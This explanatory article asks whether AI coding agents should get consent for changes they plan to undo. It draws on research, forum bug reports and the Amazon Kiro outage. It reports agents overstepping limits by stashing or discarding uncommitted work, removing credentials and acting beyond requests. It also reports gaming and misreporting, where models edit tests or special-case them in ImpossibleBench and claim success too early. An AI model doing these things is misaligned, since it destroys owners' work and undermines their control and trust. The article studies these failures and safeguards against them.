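# Should AI agents get consent for temporary changes they plan to undo?

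## What counts as a temporary change, and what consent means here

An AI agent is an AI model that acts through tools, such as a command line or a web browser. Agents often change something for a few minutes and then put it back. Here, a temporary change is one that the agent intends, when making it, to undo before or soon after the task ends. Designers of agents have to decide whether such a change needs the agreement of the person whose files or settings the agent touches. The question is easiest to see in programming, where agents make many small changes on somebody else's machine.

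### The running example

A developer who has spent the morning on a half-finished feature asks a coding agent why one of the project's tests fails. The agent sets aside the developer's uncommitted edits with `git stash`, turns off a rate limit in a settings file, and disables a second test. After finding the fault, it re-enables the test, turns the rate limit back on, restores the edits, and answers the question.

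The developer asked for an explanation, not for any file to be changed, so all three changes are side effects. If everything goes well, none of them will remain at the end of the task.

A coding agent reads, edits and runs software on a developer's machine or server. *Coding agent fundamentals*, a UT Austin lecture, divides this work among three layers of software. The model chooses the next step. A program around the model, called the harness, checks that step against a policy and passes it to the right tool, and the operating system runs the command. Nothing on disk changes until the harness runs the tool. These steps repeat until the model stops calling tools and answers. In the lecture's example, the agent starts six commands from one short request by a developer.

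Version control software keeps the history of a project's files, and Git is the usual choice. A developer records a version by making a "commit". The "unsaved" edits in the example are on the disk, but they were made after the last commit, so Git's history does not yet contain them. Git's *Stashing and Cleaning* explains that `git stash` stores such edits on a stack and returns the files to their last committed state, so that a developer can switch to other work without committing something half-done. The agent uses it instead to check whether the morning's edits caused the test to fail. If the test still fails on the committed version, they are not the cause.

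A settings file is a text file that controls how a program behaves. The rate limit in this one caps how many requests a client can send to the service per minute, which protects the service from overload. A test that sends hundreds of requests can hit the cap and fail for a reason unrelated to the fault.

An automated test is a short program that runs one piece of the software and compares the result with the expected one. Developers run their tests together as a suite and call the suite "green" when no test fails unexpectedly. According to *How to use skip and xfail*, a guide to the Python testing tool pytest, a skipped test does not run and the suite stays green. While the agent's mark is in place, a green suite therefore doesn't show whether the code covered by the second test works.

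### What "I will undo it" asserts

An agent might defend all three changes by saying "I will undo it". That combines four separate claims: the agent can undo the change, it intends to, it will, and nothing that matters to anyone will happen in the meantime. Each of the first three can be true even if the next one is false.

Take the skipped test. *Revisable by Design*, a theory of how agents can revise work in progress, has a formal definition of reversibility that fits it well. In *Revisable by Design* (2026), an action a is reversible if some inverse action a⁻¹ exists such that exec(a⁻¹) ∘ exec(a) ≡ id: carrying out a and then its inverse leaves the world as if the agent had done neither. Deleting one line reverses the skip, so the skip passes. But the definition concerns the action and the available tools, and it makes no reference to anybody's plans. An agent that judges the second test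 unreliable may leave the line where it is. The change was then reversible all along and never temporary. (Intention need mean no more here than that the agent's plan contains the undoing step.)

There is some evidence that agents leave that step out even when they could take it. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026), in *Implicit Intelligence*, tested 16 models on 205 simulated iPhone tasks whose requests carried unstated requirements. In one task, a user wants less on-screen motion for a video-editing session, and the calendar shows that the session ends in two hours. Across ten models, agents had no plan to switch the setting back in 64% of the requests with this sort of time limit. In another task, a user asks for fewer distractions while reading, and agents turned off the ocean sounds the user had chosen as a background and left them off. Across seven models, agents failed to restore a setting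 like this in 58% of the scenarios that involved a temporary change. These figures don't estimate how often current agents forget, because Sirdeshmukh and Wetter kept only scenarios that at least one leading model failed, and the models date from early 2026 or before.

An agent can also intend to restore the developer's edits and fail. The session may crash while the edits are still stashed, or the agent may restore them slightly wrong. For example, the developer may have "staged" some edits, which means selecting them for the next commit. A plain `git stash apply` restores the contents of the files but not that selection. According to Git's documentation, the agent has to add the `--index` option to restore both. The basic stash command also leaves new files that Git does not yet track where they are, so the agent may not be looking at a clean copy of the committed version. An option stashes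 those files too, but according to the manual it then removes them from the working folder, so they would be missing if the agent forgot to restore the stash.

Even if the agent restores all three things exactly, its changes may have caused harm in the meantime. The rate limit was off for four minutes, and if the settings file governs a test server that colleagues share, someone's runaway script may have flooded the server in that time. The developer may have opened a file, seen the morning's work gone and begun to retype it. Restoring the earlier state can also do damage itself. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, point out that putting back a saved copy of a file can erase a colleague's later work. They found the same with databases: removing a table that the agent added can delete a row that someone has since put into it, even though the database then looks exactly as it did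 before the agent acted. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) notes that reverting a local file does not retract a release, and recommends that designers describe an undo by its consequences as well as by the command. If the team published a version while the second test was off, removing the skip does not withdraw that version.

The four facts also differ in when anyone can know them. When it acts, an agent can check whether some action would reverse the change and whether its own plan includes that action. It can only predict whether the reversal will succeed and what will happen before then. An owner who agrees because the agent has promised to undo the change is therefore relying on a prediction.

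### Four courses of action

At each of the three steps the agent can do one of four things. For the stash they look like this:

| Course | What the agent does | What the developer can still do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ask first | Stops and asks whether it may set the edits aside | Refuse before anything changes |
| Announce and proceed | Writes that it is setting the edits aside and will restore them, and carries on | Interrupt, if watching |
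| Report afterwards | Mentions in its final answer that it set the edits aside and put them back | Check the restoration and look for damage |
| Say nothing | Explains the fault and leaves the stash out | Find the command in an event log, if the system keeps one |

Agents usually ask for consent through an approval prompt, which stops the agent until a person answers yes or no. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, Manual mode does this for most file edits and shell commands, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced an alternative because frequent prompts kept developers from starting a large task and walking away, and some developers had started switching the checks off altogether.

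Practitioners describe the same problem. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 people who use such agents at work and then surveyed 115. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". A third of the respondents who answered the questions on permissions said they had become less careful about requests over time, and the study cites a figure that Claude Code users approve 93% of prompts. When a developer approves a prompt without reading it, the agent has asked first but has not obtained meaningful consent.

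An announcement differs from a report only if someone is there to read it when it is made. If an agent announces a change at 12:05 and the developer is at lunch until one o'clock, the developer is in effect reading a report. In the same survey, 69.2% of respondents said they interrupt, redirect or stop an agent while it works, and 52.3% said they check the result once it has finished (they could choose both).

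Even if the agent says nothing, the developer may still be able to find out what it did, since the system may record each action as it happens. Salerno and colleagues found that 57.9% of respondents wanted persistent activity information or audit logs of this kind. But a log only helps a person who opens it, and a developer who finds the project unchanged has little reason to.

### Consent, disclosure and standing permission

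Consent is the owner's agreement, given before the change. Disclosure is telling the owner about the change at any time, whether or not the agent seeks agreement. An agent can get consent by asking first. Announcing or reporting a change discloses it without obtaining consent, because a developer who sees the announcement and lets it continue may have had no objection or may not have had time to stop the agent.

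Asking for consent before every command would make an agent impractical to use, so most products also offer standing permission, which is consent given in advance to a class of changes. In Claude Code, a developer can write an allow rule that lets the agent run matching actions without asking. An ask rule forces a prompt, and a deny rule blocks the action in every mode. Because these rules match tools and commands, an allow rule for `git stash` applies whether or not the agent later restores the stashed changes.

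Claude Code's auto mode is harder to classify. Anthropic now starts terminal sessions in this mode on several of its paid plans. In auto mode, a second model, the classifier, reviews actions in place of the user, but it does not review edits to files in the working folder, except in a few protected locations. So the agent in the example could ordinarily turn off the rate limit and skip the second test without asking the developer. The classifier does review the stash. By default it blocks `git stash drop` and `git stash clear`, which delete stashed work, but plain `git stash` is not on Anthropic's list of blocked commands.

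Claude Code shows a notice the first time it starts a session in auto mode by default, and the developer can switch modes at any time. This is some evidence that the developer consents to what auto mode allows. But the vendor chose the default, and leaving it unchanged may not amount to agreeing to everything it lets through. The classifier's approval does not resolve this doubt, because it is a safety check by another model and the owner has no part in it.

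A developer can also forbid something in conversation, for example by telling the agent to leave the morning's edits alone. The classifier treats this as a boundary until the developer lifts it. But it rereads the conversation each time to find the boundary, which can be lost when Claude Code condenses a long session. Anthropic recommends a deny rule to anyone who wants a hard guarantee.

A developer who has clicked "allow" forty times has not given standing permission. They may have been tired or in a hurry, and Salerno and colleagues argue that designers should not read repeated approval as a wish to have the same decision made automatically. Wide access does not give an agent permission to use all of it either. One of their interviewees gave an agent access to an entire workspace and asked for a change to one project, and the agent changed other projects as well. Approving a plan also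 does not mean approving its result. UT Austin teaches students to treat these as two decisions and warns that people skip the second.

All of this assumes that the user, meaning whoever gives the agent its task, is the right person to ask. The owner is the person or organisation entitled to decide about the thing the agent changes. In the example, the developer is the user and also owns the unsaved edits, but the rate limit may belong to the team that runs the server, and the second test to the colleague who wrote it. Salerno and colleagues observe that the mechanisms agents use in practice all route decisions through the user, so an approval prompt reaches neither the team nor the colleague. If the developer clicks "yes" on the team's behalf, the agent has disclosed the change to the user but has not obtained consent from anyone entitled to give it.

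### Two opposed intuitions

Suppose the agent made its three changes, all four facts held, and the developer came back from lunch to a correct answer and an unchanged project. Many people would first say that the agent had nothing to ask about, because it left no lasting effect and a prompt would have demanded more attention than the change was worth. Others would object that the edits belonged to the developer and the rate limit to the server team, and that the agent had no right to decide that either could do without theirs for four minutes.

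Practitioners hold both views. Salerno and colleagues report that people consider whether an action can be undone, and see deleting something easy to restore as very different from making an irreversible system change. But one interviewee ruled out changes to "any kind of settings", without making an exception for settings the agent would restore. Another relies on backups and Git to make mistakes recoverable, but would still rather do any deleting personally. The researchers did not ask about temporary changes as such, so we can't tell from their study how many people would take either view in the case of the stash.

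The intuition that the agent needs no permission depends on all four facts and weakens if any of them is in doubt. The intuition that it does need permission starts from whose property it is, so it would hold even if the undoing were proved perfect. Waghmare and Sufi rate how recoverable an agent's actions are, but they keep that rating separate from authorization and don't let reversibility substitute for it. Whether authorization is still owed when an interference leaves no trace is an old dispute in ethics and law, and the agent's four-minute change to the rate limit is a small new case of it.

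## How coding agents stash work, edit settings and edit tests

Coding agents working on real projects have made all three kinds of changes in the running example. Some of the most detailed accounts are bug reports that users of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in coding agent, posted on the company's forum in 2025 and 2026. Each report is one user's account of one session, so the reports show what can go wrong but not how often.

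### Stashed and discarded edits

*Cursor IDE silently runs git stash + git reset HEAD* (Razumovskiy, 2026) describes a session of about two and a half hours on 28 March 2026, in which the agent had edited more than 25 files. At 22:05 a `git stash` set aside every uncommitted edit in the project, across 45 files. Razumovskiy had not asked for this and saw no notice. Razumovskiy lists both a stash and a reset, but one command may account for both, since stashing also resets the files. The editor's Git extension log contains neither command, but it shows modified files at 22:05:07 and a clean folder five seconds later.

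The edits stayed in the stash, and the agent went on working from the old versions. It had also lost track of its earlier changes because Cursor had condensed the conversation. The post's title ends "all uncommitted changes lost", but Razumovskiy found the stash and could recover the work.

Razumovskiy asked whether Cursor's checkpoint feature, which saves earlier versions of files, had caused this. A Cursor employee replied that checkpoints are separate from Git and use neither command. The employee attributed the stash to an apparent bug, in which "an internal workspace operation ran destructive git commands without prompting", and called this a known class of issue. The thread ends before anyone finds the trigger. According to the logs, the agent was only reading files when the stash happened, so the model may not have been involved. If so, training the model to ask before stashing would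 not have helped, and it could not have disclosed a change it had no information about.

In another case that month, the agent chose the command itself. Kunze (2026), in *Cursor deleting critical files on remote pi by git commands*, reported that a user with little knowledge of Git asked the agent to "git and sync" a workstation and a remote machine that ran the application. The remote machine had refused an update because its project folder contained uncommitted changes. To clear the folder, the agent logged in and ran `git stash push -u`, which also removes new, untracked files. Those files included credentials that the application needed to run.

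The agent then completed the update the user had requested, but it had not asked about the untracked files first, and Kunze mentions no step that put them back. The agent had labelled the stash "pre-sync", as if someone would return to it. Cursor's staff agreed that the agent should have inspected the machine and asked, and they explained how to get the files out of the stash. The credentials were probably recoverable, but a live system was without them in the meantime.

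Unlike a stash, which keeps a copy, `git restore` overwrites files with an earlier version and saves nothing. In *Cursor agent just delete my changes by "git restore" in sandbox*, staff confirmed that an agent had removed a user's uncommitted changes with this command. In *Bug Report* (2025), a user said an agent had overwritten uncommitted work with Git commands despite being told to request approval before making changes. Another user reported in *Agent parallel subagents overwrite dirty worktree / destructive git recovery wastes tokens* that several agents working in the same folder had overwritten one another's edits, and that the recovery attempt then wiped earlier uncommitted work.

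Users can also blame the wrong program. On 30 March 2026 a developer reported that every ten minutes Claude Code was running `git reset --hard`, which discards uncommitted edits to tracked files. The developer had found more than 95 resets over 36 hours. Pico (2026) repeated the claim the same day in *Claude Code's git reset --hard Problem Is Bigger Than a Bug* and treated it as a failure of authorization. Edits had been lost, but the developer later traced the resets to a tool of their own, which they had left running for testing.

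### Debugging code and settings

Programmers often add lines that print or log values while they look for a fault, then delete them afterwards. In December 2025, a Cursor user reported finding eleven such insertions in two source files (*AI agent injects telemetry code into source files without consent*, 2025). Each sent a message to an address on the user's machine. Labels in the code such as "debug-session" suggest that the agent added them to trace a fault.

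The code stayed after the session ended. By then no server was responding at that address, and the browser console filled with hundreds of connection errors. The user said that nobody had asked for consent and that the code went into version control unnoticed, although they wrote in the same report that they had spotted it in a check before committing. No work was lost. Cursor's staff called the issue serious and said the agent should neither insert debugging code without explicit consent nor leave it behind.

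Leftovers like these seem to be rare in finished work. Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, studied 7,660 successful runs of GitHub's Copilot command-line agent with 18 recent models. They reverted each block of changed code in turn and reran the tests. If the tests still passed, they counted the block as unneeded and traced it to the step in which the agent wrote it. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 Python tasks, they found 3,987 unneeded blocks in 6,728 patches (the full sets of changes agents submit). Only 154 of these, in 55 patches, came from steps in which the agent was exploring the code or reproducing a fault.

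So fewer than one patch in a hundred contained leftover debugging code. This is better evidence of how often agents clean up than one forum report, but it covers only runs that solved the task, not sessions that crashed or that the user abandoned, where an agent is most likely to miss its clean-up step. Goel and colleagues graded finished patches, so their figures also don't show how many debugging lines an agent added and then removed.

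There is less evidence about settings. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) gave agents routine tasks in real software projects. In some, the agent only had to run or test one function and report the result. A language model read the logs and flagged runs in which the agent had changed its environment more than the task required, for example by installing packages or altering system configuration. The share of flagged runs reached 53% on the tasks of running or testing a function, but was much lower when the task was to write code, at 9.83% for Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model.

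These figures mix temporary and lasting changes, because Do and colleagues did not record whether the agent put a setting back. However, they did not count files that the agent created and then removed before the end. An agent could therefore briefly clutter somebody's project folder and still get a perfect score for creating files.

Some changes to a check last for only one command. In an example from Anthropic, an agent's command to deploy software failed a preliminary check, and the agent retried with an option that skips verification. Auto mode blocks the retry because it could affect shared infrastructure. The agent would have had no setting to restore, but the unchecked software would have stayed in place.

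### Amazon's Kiro outage

The most widely reported case concerns Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business. On 20 February 2026, Reuters relayed a Financial Times report of a 13-hour interruption in December 2025 to a system that customers use. Engineers had allowed Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, to make certain changes, and it decided to "delete and recreate the environment". According to The Decoder, the newspaper's sources were four people familiar with the matter.

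Amazon disputes this account. It attributes the interruption to user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and says that a person or any other tool could have caused the same problem. The interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they are spending, in one of 39 regions. Amazon says no customer contacted it about the interruption. It told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it acts.

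In its public statement, Amazon neither confirms nor denies that Kiro deleted an environment. The two accounts may well describe the same events but differ over the cause. The newspaper stresses what the agent decided to do, while Amazon stresses the permissions that let it. If the newspaper's version is right, Kiro planned to put the environment back, and comparing the system before and after might have shown little difference, because the harm came from the 13 hours in between.

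The engineers had also given a kind of consent by letting Kiro make changes. Neither account establishes whether they knew the changes would include a deletion, or whether they had the authority to approve one. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory, so a second person must now approve access to production systems, the ones customers use.

The dispute continued after later outages. Fortune (2026) reported that internal Amazon documents had listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", and that the reference to AI disappeared before a meeting about the incidents. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI and that AI was not its cause.

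### Skipping a test and rewriting it

The skip in the running example is useful only during the search for the fault, and it doesn't change the test itself.

Suppose a test expects a function to return 4, but the function returns 5. An agent can make the test pass by changing the 4 to a 5, but this alters the requirement and leaves the fault in the code. Unlike a temporary change, this edit only works if it is still there when somebody looks at the results, so the agent has no reason to undo it. It is also harder to notice than a skipped test, because pytest lists skipped tests as skipped but shows the rewritten test as an ordinary pass.

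A skip the agent never removes can have the same effect. Many edits to tests are legitimate, because requirements change and new code needs new tests. Goel and colleagues found that 81.5% of agents' patches on SWE-bench Verified edited a test file. The tests agents added caught 68.1% of the small artificial bugs the researchers planted, so an edited test file alone is not a sign of cheating.

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, altered the tests in existing programming tasks to contradict the written specification. In the "one-off" version they changed one expected value, and in the "conflicting" version they added a test that contradicts an existing one. They told the agents to follow the specification, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong. An agent that passes every test must therefore have cheated, either by breaking the specification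 or by tampering with the tests. Each version had 349 tasks from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, which involve projects with many files, and 103 shorter tasks from LiveCodeBench.

GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but on only 2.9% of the shorter one-off tasks. Claude Opus 4.1 cheated on 50% of the conflicting SWE-bench tasks.

Claude models and Qwen3-Coder cheated by editing the tests in more than 79% of the conflicting SWE-bench tasks they passed. In one run, a test required that two objects not be identical. Claude Sonnet 3.7 changed it to require that they were, and added a comment defending the change. GPT-5 and OpenAI's o3 more often left the tests alone and wrote code just to pass them, for example by recognising a particular test and returning the required answer.

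Zhong and colleagues then tried several remedies on the SWE-bench tasks:

- They made the tests read-only, which stopped agents from editing them but not from writing code to fool them.
- They loosened the instructions, and GPT-5's rate on the conflicting tasks rose from 54% to 66%.
- They let the agent end the task by flagging it for a human. GPT-5's rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less.

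The last result is the most relevant to consent. At least some models cheated much less once they could easily hand the problem to a person.

These rates do not show how often agents tamper with tests on ordinary tasks, because every task was impossible to pass honestly and the models date from 2025. The experiment also measured only whether the tests passed at the end, so it does not show how often agents skip a test and then restore it.

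### How often agents go beyond the request

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 sessions of real use, recorded between September 2024 and April 2026, and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to something it had done. In 38.33% of these episodes the agent had broken an explicit instruction or limit, and in 10.20% it had gone beyond the request. Agents repeatedly took a request for an explanation as permission to change code, as the agent in the running example does. In 22.58% of episodes the agent had misreported its own work, usually by claiming success too early.

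Most episodes wasted the developer's time and reduced their trust but did not damage the system. In 8.44% of episodes, the damage was easy to reverse. Only 11 episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse. In one of them, the agent rewrote a project's Git history and deleted uncommitted work. The count of 11 is approximate because the language model that rated severity matched the human experts on only 64% of a test sample.

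The study's main limitation is that Tang and colleagues could count only what developers noticed and complained about. If an agent stashed someone's edits, restored them and did not mention it, the data would not include it. The percentages are also shares of complaints, so they don't measure how likely a session is to go wrong.

A controlled experiment can catch actions that no user notices. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran four agent products through 500 harmless tasks, about 7,500 runs in all, and recorded commands and file operations as they happened. They counted an action as overeager if the user had not authorised it, even implicitly, and it either changed something or read sensitive data. By that definition, an unauthorised change counts even if the agent later undoes it. But the automatic checks looked only for violations the researchers had specified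 in advance, so the results give no separate rate for temporary changes.

Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI took overeager actions in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the model. OpenHands, which stops to ask before continuing, took them in 0.2% to 4.5%. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rate ranged from 1.1% to 27.7% across products, which is fairly strong evidence that the software around a model greatly affects how often it takes such actions. Qu and colleagues ran the products with permission checks off, so users who leave them on should see lower rates.

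In the same study, Claude Code took no overeager actions in the paired tasks when the prompt stated what the user had consented to, compared with a rate of 17.1% when it didn't. Developers rarely write such a statement, so the higher figure is probably closer to ordinary use.

### Rules and blocks

Some projects now forbid agents to stash without being asked. OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant used through messaging apps, keeps a file of instructions for the coding agents that work on its code. An early change to that file, *docs(agents): forbid git stash without consent*, told agents not to create, apply or drop a stash "unless Peter explicitly asks". The stated reason is that other agents may be working at the same time. A stash in a shared folder removes everyone's uncommitted edits, so an agent that means to set aside only its own work can also remove edits another agent is still working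 on.

By March 2026, OpenClaw's *Repository Guidelines* (2026) had replaced the mention of Peter with a general condition that someone must explicitly request the stash. They applied the same rule to an option that stashes automatically while Git fetches updates, and added similar bans on switching branches. The stash rule makes no exception for an agent that intends to restore the edits. It also covers applying a stash, so an agent that wrongly stashed edits needs a request before restoring them. Agents need approval in the conversation before editing lists of expected failures, or similar files, to silence a failing check.

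A model can fail to follow written instructions like these. Cursor's staff suggested a similar rule to the user who lost work to `git restore`, but warned that it wasn't guaranteed to work.

Since version 2.1.183, Claude Code's auto mode has also blocked four kinds of command unless the user asked to discard local work: `git reset --hard` and `git checkout -- .`, which discard uncommitted edits; `git clean -fd`, which deletes untracked files; and `git stash drop`, which deletes a stash. The same version blocks commands that tear down cloud infrastructure unless the user asked to remove those specific resources, and it stops the agent from amending commits it did not make in the current session.

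This block is meant to prevent destruction. `git stash push -u`, which removed the credential files in Kunze's case, is not one of the four blocked commands, presumably because Git keeps a copy of what it removes. OpenClaw's rule, which is meant to prevent interference, would have prevented the removal if the agent had obeyed it. If Cursor's diagnosis is right, neither would have prevented Razumovskiy's stash, because both govern commands that a model chooses, and the editor's own code ran that one.

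## Checking that the change can be undone

Claude Code's auto mode blocks `git stash drop` but not `git stash`, presumably because only the first destroys the developer's edits. Waghmare and Sufi extend this kind of distinction to agents' actions in general. They sort actions into five classes by how well someone could recover from them and suggest a policy for each.

| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested policy |
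| --- | --- | --- |
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because the action changes nothing outside the agent | Act |
| R1, restorable | Writing back a recorded prior state that the agent controls and no outsider has seen changed | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A further action that reaches an acceptable equivalent at a known, limited cost | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance |
| R3, hard to recover | A human, an outside process or open-ended effort; also covers changes to access, credentials and availability | Ask each time |
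| R4, irreversible | Nothing works, as when the agent discloses a secret or destroys the only copy | Never act autonomously |

A temporary change that goes to plan belongs in R1, where the agent acts without asking and then notifies. In the running example, the agent would mention the change in a sentence of its final answer, without prompting the developer for permission. The budget in R2 is a kind of standing permission. The agent may take even an R4 action if the owner explicitly authorises it.

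The class describes an action that works as requested, so it doesn't cover a crash halfway through. An action with several effects gets the class of its least recoverable effect, and an unclassified tool counts as R4. Waghmare and Sufi also wrote software that applies the classes. By default, it stops the agent for R2 to R4, which on replayed logs produced about as many prompts as stopping it before every write. For R0 and R1, the product's own permission settings apply, so whether the owner gets a notice depends on the product.

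### Three conditions for exact restoration

According to Waghmare and Sufi, an agent can restore something exactly only if:

- a full record of the prior state exists, either in a version history or in a copy made beforehand;
- the agent can already write that state back without another person's help;
- nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

An event log may meet only the first condition, since an agent can know a setting's old value without having permission to restore it.

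The stash does well on all three. Git records the edits and which of them the developer had staged, and the agent can restore both under the developer's account. If only this developer uses the folder, nobody else is likely to act on the older files. In a folder that several agents share, like OpenClaw's, another agent may already have acted on them.

The skipped test is also easy to restore, because the agent only has to delete the line it added. But if an automatic build runs the tests from that folder while the skip is there, colleagues may act on a passing result that didn't include the skipped test.

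The rate limit change is harder to undo. The agent must record the old value before overwriting it so that it can restore the file. But some services read their settings only when they start, and the agent may not be allowed to restart this one. Restoring the file can't undo any requests that got through while the limit was off. The limit also protects the server's availability, which Waghmare and Sufi put in R3. So the agent should probably ask each time it makes this edit on a shared test server, but the edit could be R1 on a server that runs only on the developer's machine.

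This dependence on circumstances shows up in Waghmare and Sufi's ratings. Their registry assigns a class to each of 536 tools, and only 31 are in R1. One of the two coauthors reviewed 150 of the tools, including all 31 from R1, and confirmed the R1 rating for just one, moving 15 to R2, ten to R3 and five to R4. Of the 148 ratings completed across the whole sample, 75 matched the registry, 67 were stricter and six were more lenient.

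The review is weak evidence about which label is right. An AI system proposed 139 of the 148 ratings and the coauthor approved them in batches, so nobody has checked the registry independently. Some of the differences came from assumptions about who could reverse a change, or whether to count people who might notice it. Still, R1 is the only class that lets an agent change something without asking, and few of its labels held up in the review. An agent should therefore check the three conditions in each case rather than rely on a label attached to the tool's name.

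### Saving the prior state first

*EvoUndo* (Sah, Jain and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example of why an agent has to record the original state before changing it. When an agent raises a timeout from 30 seconds to 60, the settings then contain only the new value, so the agent can restore the old value only if it saved it. It also has to record whether the setting existed at all, because if it didn't, undoing the change means deleting the setting.

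*CoAgent* (2026) describes a design for several agents working on the same system, in which tools have one part that prepares the undo, one that acts and one that reverses the action. For a command that deletes a database, the preparation copies out the tables and rows, because nothing could rebuild them afterwards. A few tools, such as those that send email or make a payment, can't be reversed, so the system holds their calls back until other agents' work can no longer force an undo.

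Agents often get the undo wrong when they write it themselves. Sah and colleagues had a language model write 600 changes to an agent's own harness, each with a procedure for undoing it, and tested the procedures from a range of starting states. Of the 478 changes that worked, 197 (41%) could not be undone reliably. The results depended heavily on the kind of change. All 96 working changes to plain settings could be undone reliably, but 75 of 76 changes to middleware could not. Middleware is an ordered chain of components that each request passes through.

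Most of these failures came from missing tools. A reference program could repair 48 of the 197 with the undo operations the model had been given, and another 143 once the researchers added operations such as putting an item back in its old place in a list. The rate limit is like the plain settings if nothing else depends on it. The stash involves many files and their staging, but Git already has an operation that restores them.

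A product's general undo feature may not cover every change an agent makes. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes an agent whose undo log covers only file operations made through its own tools, so the log would not include a `git stash` run in the shell. For wider coverage, the agent also keeps a hidden Git repository and takes a snapshot at each step that modifies files.

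*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that can return both the project folder and the agent's conversation to an earlier step. A rewind does not undo network requests, calls to outside services or changes to the state of programs running outside the folder. The snapshots also leave out `.env` files, where many projects keep settings and passwords, and the top-level `.git` directory, where Git keeps its stashes. In the running example, a rewind should therefore restore the developer's files but leave a stale stash behind, and it would not restore the rate limit if that was set in a `.env` file.

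These are research systems that prioritize recovery. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents that keep memory and state between sessions, calls rollback the rarest capability in that research and finds that undoing effects on outside systems is even rarer.

### Restoring the old state can erase later work

Restoring even a perfect copy of the prior state can erase changes that somebody else has made since. Waghmare and Sufi tested this with small text files. An agent edited a file, sometimes another person edited it afterwards, and the researchers then tried to remove only the agent's edit. They compared three methods. The first restored the saved copy of the whole file. The second did so only if the file hadn't changed since the agent's edit. The third, a three-way merge, used the saved original, the agent's version and the current version to work out who had made which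 changes.

| After the agent's edit | Restore the whole file | Restore only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody edits the file | Original restored | Original restored | Original restored |
| Someone edits another paragraph | Later work erased | No restoration, later work kept | Agent's edit removed, later work kept |
| Someone edits the same line | Later work erased | No restoration, later work kept | No restoration, later work kept |

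The result in each cell was the same for all four versions of the file, which differed in their characters and line endings. In the remaining 12 of the 48 observations, no saved copy was available and the agent's edit did not go ahead.

The formal definition in *Revisable by Design* helps to explain the middle row, because it requires only that the agent's change *a* and its inverse *a*⁻¹ cancel out. Suppose that a colleague makes a change *b* in between. The right result is then whatever *b* alone would have produced:

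exec(*a*⁻¹) ∘ exec(*b*) ∘ exec(*a*) ≡ exec(*b*)

This follows from the definition if *a*⁻¹ and *b* give the same result in either order, because the agent can then treat its undo as though it came right after its own change. That condition can hold when the agent removes its edit to one paragraph and the colleague edits another. Restoring a saved copy meets the published definition but fails this condition, because restoring the original file after *b* erases the colleague's change.

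*Baseline* (2025), which deals with versions of shared data, states the same goal in words: undoing an operation should give what "would have happened" if that operation had never occurred but all the later ones had. If someone has since overwritten the value, undoing the original write should have no effect.

Waghmare and Sufi's database example has the same problem. They lost a row in both of their tests with SQLite, a small database program, but comparing the database at the start and end would have shown no difference.

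The researchers got better results with a narrower undo that reversed the agent's update only where the value was still the one the agent had written. It restored the old value without affecting later edits to other rows. If someone had since changed the same row, the undo left the newer value in place.

Sah and colleagues ran a larger test, with 300 tasks in which a second change followed the one to be undone. Restoring a snapshot of everything always erased the second change. Restoring only the values that the first change had touched succeeded in all 300 tasks when the second change was elsewhere, and in 159 when it was in the same part of the system, such as the same list. The procedures written by the language model succeeded less often, in 243 and 131 tasks.

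So the agent in the running example should delete the skip line it added and reset the value it changed in the settings file, rather than restore saved copies of whole files. It can't undo the stash as narrowly. If the developer has come back from lunch and begun to retype the missing work, Git will normally refuse to restore the stash over the new text. The agent then has to leave both versions where they are and tell the developer.

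### Undo commands with exceptions

Some undo commands restore most of the prior state but silently leave out the rest. When a developer merges two lines of work in Git, marker files record what is being merged until the developer commits the result. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent commit such a merge and then undo the commit with a soft reset, the documented method. The reset restored the files, the staging and the position in the history, but not the markers. Without them, Git would record the developer's next commit as an ordinary one and lose the link to the other line of work.

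The same command works on an ordinary commit unless a colleague has committed something since. In that case, "go back one commit" removes the colleague's commit from the branch and leaves the agent's in place. The colleague's file stays on disk.

Waghmare and Sufi did not test `git stash`, but their closest test involved staging. A developer can stage one version of a file and then keep editing it. When the agent unstaged such a file and staged it again, this staged the newer text instead of the version the developer had chosen.

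Browser agents face a similar difficulty when they close a tab and mean to reopen it. When the researchers reopened a closed tab, Chromium and Firefox restored unsaved text in a plain form field, but Safari returned an empty field. All three browsers lost text in a rich-text editor. If the page itself had saved every keystroke, the text came back in all three. An agent can't tell from the command "close tab" whether unsaved text will come back.

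For these experiments, the researchers chose small artificial files, databases and web pages to test particular claims. The Git and SQLite tests covered six tools and 16 situations, with two versions of the text in each. The later edits came one at a time and never during the undo. A single failure is enough to show that an undo command has an exception, but these tests don't show how often an undo would work on a real project.

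### Definitions and scores without observers

*Revisable by Design* has a simpler scheme than Waghmare and Sufi's because it serves a different purpose, which is to work out what an agent can still salvage when a user changes the request halfway through. It sorts actions into four classes: idempotent actions change nothing, reversible ones have an exact inverse, compensable ones can only be compensated for, and irreversible ones can't even be compensated for. It follows from these definitions that if an earlier action conflicts with the new request, there is nothing to undo if the action was idempotent, and usually little is lost in undoing it if it was reversible. If it was compensable, some loss is unavoidable, and if it was irreversible, the agent can no longer satisfy the new request in full.

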